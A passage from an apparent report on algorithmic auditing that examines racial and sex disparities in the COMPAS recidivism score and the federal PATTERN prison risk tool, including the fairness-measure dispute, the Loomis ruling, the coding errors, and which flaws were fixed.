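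The duty falls on the organisation using the tool, which may not know what the tool predicts. Obermeyer asked Congress to stop developers from describing a cost prediction as a measure of "health risks" or "health needs", which he said many did. He also wanted outsiders to test algorithms on new data. He has an interest in that proposal because he co-founded a company that offers such tests, though charitable funding makes them free. The model cards that the government now proposes to abolish could give hospitals some of the same information.

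In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but not its section on decision tools. HHS confirmed in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), published on 2 June, that the rest of the rule remains in force.

It is less clear whether HHS will enforce the rule. Hospitals and insurers had to comply with its section on decision tools by 1 May 2025. Shortly before then, the American College of Radiology warned that changed priorities, a large reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions harder to judge. There appears to be no public case of HHS using the rule against a hospital or insurer over a cost-predicting algorithm.

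## The COMPAS recidivism score

In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, Northpointe's software for estimating whether criminal defendants will reoffend, wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Unlike Optum, which confirmed that its program was biased and helped test a remedy, Northpointe rejected the finding. It answered that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were largely correct, and no change to the software could have satisfied both sides unless it made the predictions nearly perfect.

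### What COMPAS is for

Northpointe developed the COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) software. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reports that Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded the company in 1989. They sold it in 2011 to Constellation Software, a Canadian conglomerate, and the company now trades as equivant.

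COMPAS draws on 137 questions. Some of the answers come from criminal records and the rest from the defendant, who may be asked whether a parent ever went to prison, or whether "a hungry person has a right to steal". None of the questions is about race. Most of the answers are used to judge what help someone needs, such as drug treatment or housing. Fewer go into the risk scores, which include one for any new offence and one for violent offences. Each score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the person against a comparison group, so a 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

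Different places use the scores for different decisions. Broward County, Florida, began giving them to judges in 2008 to help decide whom to release before trial, because its jails were overcrowded. New York State adopted COMPAS for people on probation outside New York City. From 2012, Wisconsin's corrections department used the software at every step from sentencing to parole.

Brennan had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, and he said so in court in 2013, at an appeal by Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's scores, called them "about as bad as it could be" and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan's testimony, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

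### ProPublica's test in Broward County

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) set out the method behind the investigation in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of everyone it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 of these matches, about 4% were wrong.

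A person counted as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. The journalists treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
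| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

The scores therefore overstated the risk for many Black defendants who did not reoffend and understated it for many white defendants who did.

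The journalists also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. They did not adjust for other things COMPAS asks about, such as jobs and drug use. Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. So the 45% difference may largely reflect those items.

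ProPublica copied the layout of its test from a little-noticed 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who examined a competing score for 532 men in a work-release programme. The score wrongly classified 42.7% of the Black men and 27.7% of the white men as high risk. Whiteacre urged prisons and jails to check their own scores. Earlier studies of COMPAS in New York and Florida had measured its accuracy but not whether its mistakes fell more heavily on one race.

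### Northpointe's defence

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its main argument is based on a judge's need to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend. If a medium or high score means about a 60% chance of reoffending regardless of race, the judge can interpret it the same way for every defendant.

ProPublica's own figures support this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. These positive predictive values are close, and the small difference counts against the charge of bias. COMPAS also ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups. Given two defendants of the same race, it put them in the right order about 62% of the time.

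The company's second argument was that false positive rates are the wrong comparison when one group reoffends more often than the other. Age is a less political example. Young defendants reoffend more than old ones, so any useful score will be higher for the young, and a larger share of the young people who don't reoffend will have received a high score. Few people would conclude that the score had misjudged the young. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp made a similar case in a journal article that the company cites. They argued that the proper test is calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group, and that COMPAS passes it.

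Northpointe also objected that treating medium scores as predictions of reoffending had inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied that, according to the company's own manual, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. When the journalists counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them increased.

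Another of ProPublica's replies was mistaken. It correctly pointed out that a medium or high score raises the odds of reoffending more for white defendants than for Black defendants, by a factor of 2.23 against 1.61, but it concluded that white defendants with such a score were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with one. In its own table, white defendants with such a score were less likely to reoffend, at 59% against 63%, because the odds for Black defendants were higher to begin with.

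### Why both calculations can be right

The two sides were using measures that are tied together by arithmetic. Call the share of a group that reoffends *p*, and suppose the group has *N* people. The number of reoffenders is *p* × *N*, and the number the score correctly flags is that figure times the sensitivity. The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes how many false flags come with each correct one, namely (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the false flags by the number of people who don't reoffend, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

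FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

This is an identity, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, whether a computer or a judge makes it. If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ.

Take two invented groups of 1,000 people. In each, the score catches 60% of reoffenders and 60% of its flags are right:

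| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders in total | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The score treats both groups identically by the company's standard. But someone who won't reoffend has a 40% chance of being falsely flagged in Group A and a 27% chance in Group B. The rate is higher in Group A because it has more flags overall, and therefore more false ones, spread over fewer people who won't reoffend.

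In Broward, the difference in reoffending explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. By itself, it would make the rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. In addition, 72% of Black reoffenders scored above the threshold, compared with 52% of white reoffenders, which raised the ratio further. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants then lowered it to 1.9. The gap in sensitivity would be expected with a single threshold, since more Black defendants scored above it.

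Soon after the article appeared, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues formally analyzed conflicts of this kind. Their results do not settle which measure matters. A judge interpreting a score has reason to care about PPV, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that the software labels them high risk anyway.

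### What the company could have changed

To satisfy ProPublica, a vendor could have set a higher threshold for Black defendants. Raising Group A's threshold until its false positive rate fell to Group B's 27% would reduce the number of non-reoffenders flagged from 200 to about 133, but it would also miss more people who do reoffend. If the score caught 240 of them instead of 300, 64% of its flags in Group A would be right, compared with 60% in Group B, so it would be unequal by the company's standard. The vendor would also have to use race explicitly, so two people with identical answers could get different ratings, and a court might well find that unconstitutional.

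Raising the threshold for everybody avoids that problem and wrongly flags fewer people of both races. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the gap between the false positive rates shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, even though the ratio grew from about two to three. As with the British face searches, the ratio is a poor guide to how many people the errors affect. However, a higher threshold also means that more reoffenders get a reassuring score.

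More accurate predictions would help on every measure. If the score flagged 80% of reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend, the false positive rates in the invented groups would be 20% and 13%. But tools for predicting crime seem stuck well below that accuracy.

Both sides in the dispute relied on arrests to measure *p*, but arrests are a proxy label, like health costs in Optum's program. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference between 51% and 39% is a difference in policing. A score could then look well calibrated while overstating how many crimes Black defendants commit. Neither adjusting the threshold nor reanalysing the Broward data would reveal this, because the data contain only the arrests.

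Changing how officials use the scores might do more good than any of these. A false flag that leads to an offer of drug treatment does much less harm than one that leads to a longer sentence. Courts and corrections departments decide how to use the scores, though the company can influence them through its advice and marketing.

One flaw in Broward did have an available fix. Over two years, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with a high score. COMPAS failed Northpointe's own test, that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, by a much wider margin for sex than for race. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Larson and colleagues reported that Broward did not use it.

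### An error in ProPublica's data

Three years later, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, working in a private capacity, found a mistake that everyone had missed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which people in the main dataset were scored. The journalists had collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had been observed for two years. The journalists correctly dropped people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but mistakenly kept those who had.

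This left 998 reoffenders in the data who should not have been there, about 40% too many. Removing them cut the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

COMPAS's error rates are still unequal after the correction. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction did not change that group, so the rates of 45% and 23% are unchanged. The share of reoffenders with a low score hardly changed either.

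The correction does lower the positive predictive value. ProPublica had reported that 61% of people with a medium or high score reoffended. Putting the corrected reoffending rate into the identity, with the other rates unchanged, gives about 52%, so the mistake had made the software look better than it was. Northpointe's rebuttal probably has the same problem, since the company built it on ProPublica's samples.

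### Two questions against 137

In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a study in *Science Advances* that compared COMPAS with much simpler methods on the Broward data. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. So did volunteers recruited online who read short descriptions of the defendants.

The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It said the researchers were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict risk, because most of the questions concern needs and the risk assessment "has six inputs only". It suspected that the researchers had built and tested their two-question formula on the same people, which can make a formula look more accurate than it is. It also argued that if COMPAS matched the other methods, the study was further independent confirmation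 that COMPAS predicted well, with an AUROC of around 0.70, the accepted standard.

The company was right about the 137 questions, but "six inputs" is also slightly misleading. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, note that the violence score depends on up to 26 of the questions. An input such as "history of violence" can combine several answers. Testing a formula on the same people used to build it is a reasonable worry in general, but it matters little here because a formula with two inputs can barely fit the quirks of thousands of cases.

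The claim about 0.70 is generous. Larson and colleagues measured 0.64 to 0.66 in Broward on a closely related scale, and the company's earlier study found 0.68, though a New York study reached 0.71. More importantly, agencies pay for the product and defendants can't inspect it, so matching a two-question formula is a weak recommendation. Rudin and colleagues go further, saying that even the most complicated machine-learning methods don't seem to beat very simple rules at predicting reoffending. If so, buying a better model is not a promising way to reduce the errors.

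### The dispute over secrecy

Northpointe treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. The day before *Machine Bias* appeared, the company gave the journalists a general description of what went into the score, but not the calculations.

Rudin and colleagues argue that this secrecy damaged the debate on both sides. The company's manual prints an equation for the violence score in which age has a linear effect, but the effect did not seem linear in the Florida scores they studied. Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, answered that the equation was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues replied, "It is an equation!" They think misunderstandings like this one misled ProPublica too, since handling age wrongly in a comparison can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. They add that they found the flaws in ProPublica's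 analysis only because the journalists had published their data and code.

Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. That answers the complaint that agencies are buying a black box, but it doesn't help defendants, who may never learn that a typing mistake changed their score. Secrecy can also hide misuse by the agency. According to Rudin and colleagues, Broward County was using a score meant for parole to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

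I find the case for secrecy weak. If the formula is as ordinary as the company says, publishing it would risk little more than a competitor copying it. By 2020 the company seemed to be moving toward publishing it, and Rudin and colleagues welcomed its attempt to make the model public under a patent as "a big change". But *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) still describes the weights as proprietary.

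### The Loomis ruling

The most important court decision on COMPAS came seven weeks after ProPublica's article. Wisconsin prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

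Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process because its secrecy kept him from checking its accuracy, it judged him by the behaviour of a group, and it took his sex into account. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected all three arguments. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for the court that Loomis could at least check the answers behind his score, such as the number of his past arrests. She accepted that a score that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

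But the court restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must also carry written warnings:

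- The company has invoked its property rights to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
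- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The company and ProPublica each publicised the part of the ruling that suited them. The company's page is headed *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the concerns and warnings.

ProPublica's article influenced the ruling, but probably not much. The court heard the arguments in April 2016, before the article appeared, and the case was about due process from the start. Bradley cited the Broward figures to explain the concern about race, but she also cited older research, noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis, and said the court was not endorsing any study. The ruling would very likely have included the warnings about secrecy, group data and the missing Wisconsin study anyway.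 I suspect the article made the warning about race firmer.

The limits are also weaker than they look. Ruling out probation usually means sending someone to prison, so a judge who uses a score to decide that an offender is too risky for supervision comes close to the use the court forbade. The warning about race includes no numbers and no guidance on how to adjust for the problem. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, pointed out that the court relied on judges to discount the score where necessary, even though the calculation is secret and judges know no more about it than the defendant's lawyers do.

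In the five-stage sequence, Wisconsin went straight to a legal rule while the vendor was still denying the flaw. The rule changed the paperwork that accompanies the score but not the score itself.

### A revised product and its present use

The company has since released a new version, COMPAS-R Core. equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* says customers wanted a shorter tool whose weights were "clear and easy to explain". The page is undated but was probably written around 2021, since it says agencies have used the original, which dates from 1996, for 25 years.

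The new version looks like a response to the complaints about length and secrecy, which may well have reached the company through its customers. It doesn't show that the company fixed the unequal errors. The company's announcement does not mention race or ProPublica, and no public outside test appears to compare the new version's false positive rates with the old one's. Even a fully transparent score would have the same conflict between measures wherever the groups' reoffending rates differ.

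Agencies' responses are only partly documented. Broward County's sheriff's office promised in 2016 to look at ProPublica's findings "up close", and Rudin and colleagues still described the county as a user in 2020. The judge who handled most of the county's pretrial hearings had told the journalists that he hadn't relied on COMPAS for a couple of years, so his own experience had reduced COMPAS's influence before the article appeared. Wisconsin had stopped putting scores in presentence reports while the Loomis case was pending, and the ruling allowed it to start again. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, an undergraduate thesis by Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), used the state's data to examine how consistently COMPAS works in sentencing.

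No public register records which agencies have dropped or replaced COMPAS, and there seems to be no well-documented case of one doing so because of ProPublica's finding. Alternatives existed. In 2016, Kentucky and Arizona were already using the Public Safety Assessment. That tool came from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which also helped fund ProPublica. Congress was then considering a bill to require risk assessments in federal prisons, which later got their own tool, PATTERN.

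COMPAS was still in use in 2026. Severson says that hundreds of jurisdictions use it, although the sources for that figure date from 2009 and 2019. Severson studied a jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, that uses COMPAS to choose a security level for people who stay long enough for a full assessment, which normally happens within 72 hours of arrival. The study covers 40,170 stays by 18,916 people between April 2021 and December 2024.

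The jail wants to predict misconduct in custody, not new crimes after release, so the Broward error rates don't apply there. But they do suggest checking whether Black, Hispanic or Native American prisoners who cause no trouble end up in stricter custody more often than white ones. Almost ten years after *Machine Bias*, Severson planned to compare results by age and sex, but not by race.

### Fairness research and the courts

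Rudin and colleagues say that much of the research on algorithmic fairness grew out of ProPublica's article *Machine Bias*, and Barenstein calls ProPublica's data perhaps the most widely used in the field. Researchers have used the data to test new definitions of fairness and new ways of training models to meet them. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the data to compare how COMPAS treats Hispanic defendants with how it treats everyone else.

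Much of this work did not directly affect anyone in jail. A researcher could download the file, treat it as a problem about error rates and publish a solution without speaking to a court. The mistake Barenstein found had been in the file for three years, which suggests that few users had looked closely at where the numbers came from. Rudin and colleagues complain that almost none of the literature considers whether the public can see how a model works. Sarah Desmarais, who studies risk assessment, thought COMPAS was getting too much attention, given its obvious flaws and the number of alternatives.

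Far fewer people have studied how the scores affect defendants. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, which compares more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS, describes the practical effect of such tools on American justice as "almost completely unexplored". Researchers could also study this in Wisconsin, where judges sentenced people with the scores, then without them during the Loomis case, then with both the scores and the warnings. Comparing similar defendants across those periods could show whether the scores lengthened sentences and whether the warnings made any difference.

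## The federal prison risk tool PATTERN

The First Step Act, signed in December 2018, lets many federal prisoners in the United States earn earlier release by completing programmes such as job training or drug treatment. It required the Department of Justice to produce a score, PATTERN, for each prisoner's risk of reoffending. The Act also requires the attorney general to review, validate and publish the system every year and to look for "unwarranted disparities" between demographic groups. Northpointe had no such legal duty to re-test COMPAS or publish the results.

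The Department of Justice commissioned PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), and its own Bureau of Prisons uses the tool, so the vendor and the deployer are effectively the same body. A correction can reach every federal prison without any customer having to buy or install it.

### How the score works

PATTERN scores men and women separately. Each prisoner gets one score for any reoffending within three years of release, which mostly means a new arrest, and another for violent reoffending. The bureau adds points for youth, criminal record and misconduct in prison, and subtracts points for education and completed programmes. Thresholds divide the totals into minimum, low, medium and high risk, and the higher of the two risk levels becomes the prisoner's overall level.

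The threshold between low and medium risk matters most. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), a prisoner with an eligible offence earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, or 15 days if they are at minimum or low risk and their level does not rise over two assessments. The risk level also influences decisions about early release into community supervision.

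Under the current scoring, a 29-year-old man with a high school diploma, no drug problem, no history of violence or misconduct, and eight criminal history points (a federal measure of past sentences) would score 44, which is medium risk. He would get 28 points for his age and 24 for his record, and lose 2 for the diploma and 6 for having no drug problem. Completing two or three programmes would take off 6 points and turning 30 would take off 7, and either would bring him down to low risk.

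Critics worried that age, which prisoners cannot change, would account for most of the change in scores. Among men released in the 2019 fiscal year, ageing accounted for 32% of the average fall in the general score and 47% of the fall in the violence score. For women, the figures were 17% and 7%. The objection is therefore fairly strong for men's violence scores and weak for women's scores.

### The 2019 release and the changes of January 2020

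In April 2019 the Justice Department contracted three outside researchers to build PATTERN, and it released the tool that July. Justice Roundtable (2019), a coalition of civil rights groups, had urged the department not to substitute the Bureau of Prisons' existing security classification for a new tool. PATTERN was a new tool, but several of its main items, including criminal history and past violence, came from that classification.

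After the release, the department took public comments and held two listening sessions, and in January 2020 it issued version 1.2. The new version dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, two items that critics thought made racial disparities worse. It added two items that prisoners can influence, the time since their last misconduct report and the time since their last serious one. It also counted more programmes towards a lower score, and the department adjusted the points and thresholds to match.

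The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) says the department weighed competing views and wanted the most "equitable, effective, and predictive tool possible". These aims barely conflicted, since the AUROC after the changes was only 0.01 lower for the general scores and the same for the violence scores. The bureau began scoring prisoners with PATTERN only in late January 2020, so outside criticism had changed the tool before the tool affected any prisoners.

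The department had weaker evidence of racial fairness. It reported AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80 for every racial group, so PATTERN ranked people about equally well within each group. But the same score could still mean a different risk for a Black prisoner than for a white one.

### The errors found by the first review

In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two academics, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the annual reviews. They examined the developers' data and code and soon found mistakes. The agency's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes these mistakes.

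Some of the errors were misprints in the scoring guide. On the violence score, for example, the guide gave women up to 20 points for their criminal record, when the model's maximum was 10. Others were in the code behind the model. The developers had counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in prison industries as a separate work programme. They had also used people's age at release, although staff would score prisoners by their current age.

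When the reviewers corrected the code and reran the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed. They applied the new weights to the 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020, and 14,170 moved to a different risk level. Of these, 2,893 moved down across the threshold between medium and low, so the faulty weights had put them at a disadvantage. Another 2,585 moved up across it.

The first version of the review, released on 20 January 2021, said that the bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. A revised version limited this to the 1,745 whose risk level had changed because of the misprints, and set a deadline of 28 February. The attorney general had not approved the new weights, and the department wanted to consult its statutory committee of experts first. Most of the people affected by the faulty weights therefore had to wait for a new version of the tool.

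The department argued that the delay had not deprived prisoners of any credits, because the pandemic had shut down most programmes. But the bureau also used PATTERN as one of several factors in deciding whom to send to home confinement during the pandemic, so a wrong rating could still have harmed a prisoner.

Scoring by hand caused a larger error. The bureau's research office recalculated everyone's risk level by computer and found that more than 20% of prisoners had a different level from the one staff had recorded. Staff had stored only the final level, so the researchers had to pull paper files to find out why. Most of the mismatches came from complicated items, such as counts of misconduct reports and programmes. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

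Critics who had only the published scoring guide could object to an item like age at first arrest, but they probably could not have found mistakes in the code. The legal duty to review gave people who had not written the code access to it. These reviewers were not strictly external auditors, because the department paid them. An official summary calls *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) the "first external validation" of PATTERN. That label is fair in the statistical sense, because the study tested the tool on people outside the data used to build it, but two of its three authors were the department's reviewers.

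### Scores that mean different things for different groups

The second review, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), tested whether people with the same score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race. PATTERN failed this test, which is close to the one Northpointe said COMPAS passed. The table combines the review's results with those of the latest review. It shows how many percentage points higher or lower each group's reoffending rate was than that of white people of the same sex with the same score. A minus sign means that PATTERN overstated the group's risk relative to white people.

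| Group and score | Released 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, general | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men, general | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Asian men, general | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |
| Native American men, general | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black women, general | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women, general | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
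| Native American women, general | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |
| Black men, violent | +5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +4.9 |

The first figure for Black men is too small to distinguish from zero, but the gap grew with each later group in the table. These figures are averages over all scores, and they understate the problem where it matters most, at the threshold between low and medium risk. Among women released in 2014–15 who scored at that threshold, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with about 44% of Black and Hispanic women. The threshold was therefore in effect stricter for Black and Hispanic women.

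The coding errors did not cause the differences, because the reviewers found much the same ones in version 1.2. They suggest that changes in arrest rates over time may contribute, but this can't fully explain the gap for Black women, which already existed in the data used to build the tool. For Native Americans, missing records are a likely cause. Until recently, reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest records to the national police database, so many people may have looked less risky than they were.

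The reviewers calculated the point adjustments that would even out the scores for the 2014–15 group. Black women would lose about 6 points, and Native American men would gain about 15. These adjustments are harder to adopt than to calculate, because the bureau would have to score people by race and many Native American men would lose their low-risk rating.

The department also said it was moving slowly because definitions of fairness conflict, because it had to consider five racial and ethnic groups where most research considers two, and because professional testing standards do not require exact parity. The conflict between definitions is a less persuasive reason here than it was for COMPAS, because PATTERN's scores neither meant the same thing for each group nor had equal error rates across groups.

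### The corrected version and thresholds of 2022

The attorney general adopted version 1.3, with the corrected weights, in April 2022. It gives prisoners more credit for programmes. Completing 11 or more now takes 12 points off a man's general score, up from 8, and 8 points off a woman's, up from 4. The time since a man's last misconduct report now adds at most 3 points to his general score, down from 6.

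The reviewers had set the thresholds for version 1.3 to keep about the same share of prisoners in each risk level as before. The attorney general changed the thresholds for the general scores but not for the violence scores. The new thresholds took effect on 7 May 2022, according to *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, published by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers.

| Level | Men, reviewers' version | Men, adopted | Women, reviewers' version | Women, adopted |
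|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | up to 11 | up to 5 | up to 10 | up to 7 |
| Low | 12–32 | 6–39 | 11–34 | 8–38 |
| Medium | 33–44 | 40–54 | 35–51 | 39–52 |
| High | 45 or more | 55 or more | 52 or more | 53 or more |

Under the reviewers' thresholds, the 29-year-old in the earlier example would have needed both the birthday and the programmes to reach low risk. The choice of thresholds also affected many real prisoners. On the general score, the reviewers' thresholds would have put 43% of the men released in 2017 at minimum or low risk. The new thresholds put 52% of the men released in 2019 at those levels, although their average score was almost the same. The share at minimum or low risk overall rose by less, because 4.5% of the 2019 men were still medium or high risk on the violence score alone.

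If a medium or high rating counts as a prediction of reoffending, the general score's false positive rate fell from 50% for Black men released in 2017 to 41% for those released in 2019, and from 24% to 19% for white men. In exchange, the share of reoffenders rated below medium rose from 14% to 23% among Black men and from 28% to 37% among white men.

The department says the new thresholds narrowed the gaps between racial groups in who gets a high rating. The false positive rates support this, although a large gap remains. The change came four months after the second review published error rates for each group. The review may well have prompted it, but critics had been pressing the department about race since 2019. Changing the thresholds also left every score the same, so it could not make a given score mean the same thing for everyone.

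A better rating also helps only if the bureau applies the credits a prisoner has earned. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 29,934 people who had earned enough credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement between March and December 2024. The bureau had not applied all the credits for 71% of them, according to BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026).

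### What the duty to re-test achieved, and where it stopped

The errors that nobody could defend were fixed fastest. The bureau had about five weeks after the first review to rescore the people affected by misprints. Replacing the faulty weights took about 15 months because the new ones needed consultation and the attorney general's approval. The differences in what a score means remained in August 2024, nearly three years after the second review documented them.

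By then the National Institute of Justice was calling those differences its "leading concern". PATTERN predicted well overall. Among men released in 2019, the share who reoffended rose from 10% of those rated minimum risk to 31% at low, 59% at medium and 78% at high. But more than half of the Native American men rated minimum or low on the general score reoffended. The Act requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", and the institute was still looking for a way to do so.

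One idea was to predict new convictions instead of new arrests, which might reduce the effect of unequal policing. The bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley in September 2023 to collect the data, but the institute could not say when the data would be ready.

The annual reviews have also begun to come out less than once a year. They appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. In January 2026, the Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, still had no review of PATTERN for 2024 or 2025, and the bureau's *PATTERN Risk Assessment* page listed version 1.3 as the one in use.

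Every published review tested PATTERN on people who had left prison before it came into use, with scores that researchers calculated later from old records. The next review, due in 2024, was supposed to be especially informative because it would cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include prisoners whom the bureau had scored before their release.

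## Why some findings were acted on and others were not

The Justice Department corrected PATTERN's coding errors, but years later the same score still meant different things for different racial groups. The same reviewers documented both problems under the same law, so a legal duty to look for flaws can't fully explain which ones officials fix. The table compares all the main cases on factors that auditing research suggests might matter.

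| System and flaw | Publicly named? | Did vendor and critics agree on the measure? | Could outsiders re-test it? | Main cost of repair | Who could order a change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Face++: gender labels | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Vendor: retraining. Customers: almost nothing | Nobody | Large improvement, confirmed by re-audit |
| Amazon: gender labels | Yes | No | Yes | Vendor: retraining. Customers: little | Nobody | Gap nearly gone 14 months later |
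| British police face search: false matches | Only after a year | Yes | No | Vendor: nothing. Police: fewer leads | Police chiefs | Fixed, then reversed |
| Epic: first sepsis model | Yes | No | Yes, hospitals with a licence | Vendor: new model. Hospitals: training and testing it | FDA, in principle | Fixed where hospitals installed version 2 |
| Moleanalyzer Pro: ink and scale bars | Yes | No public reply | Yes, with a copy of the product | Vendor: probably retraining. Doctors: cleaner photographs | Device regulators, in principle | Instructions restrict use; no known change to the software |
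| Optum: cost as a measure of need | Yes | Only in private | Only with a customer's data | Vendor: retraining and legal risk. Hospitals: unclear | State regulators | Remedy tested; no sign of release |
| COMPAS: unequal false positive rates | Yes | No | Partly, through public records | Vendor: failing its own standard. Courts: more missed reoffenders, or thresholds that differ by race | Courts, over use of the scores | Warnings in Wisconsin; no known fix |
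| PATTERN: coding errors | Yes | Yes | Only official reviewers | Low | Attorney general | Fixed |
| PATTERN: scores that differ in meaning by race | Yes | Partly | Only official reviewers | Scoring prisoners by race | Attorney general | Not fixed by August 2024 |

These nine well-documented flaws are enough to show that several common explanations are incomplete. They can't show how often publication leads to fixes, and some of the entries are judgement calls.

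### Publicity and private notice

Birhane and colleagues found that academic audits tended to produce the most visible changes when they named a product and journalists, activists and regulators then took up the result. The researchers also advise auditors to say exactly what the company should do, since companies are more likely to respond to a specific demand.

But critics or officials eventually named every product in the table, so naming alone can't explain the different results. Public naming isn't always necessary for a fix either, because British police raised their threshold more than a year before the public heard about the bias. A specific demand also doesn't guarantee a fix. Obermeyer's team helped Optum test a replacement for the cost label, but there is still no sign that customers received it.

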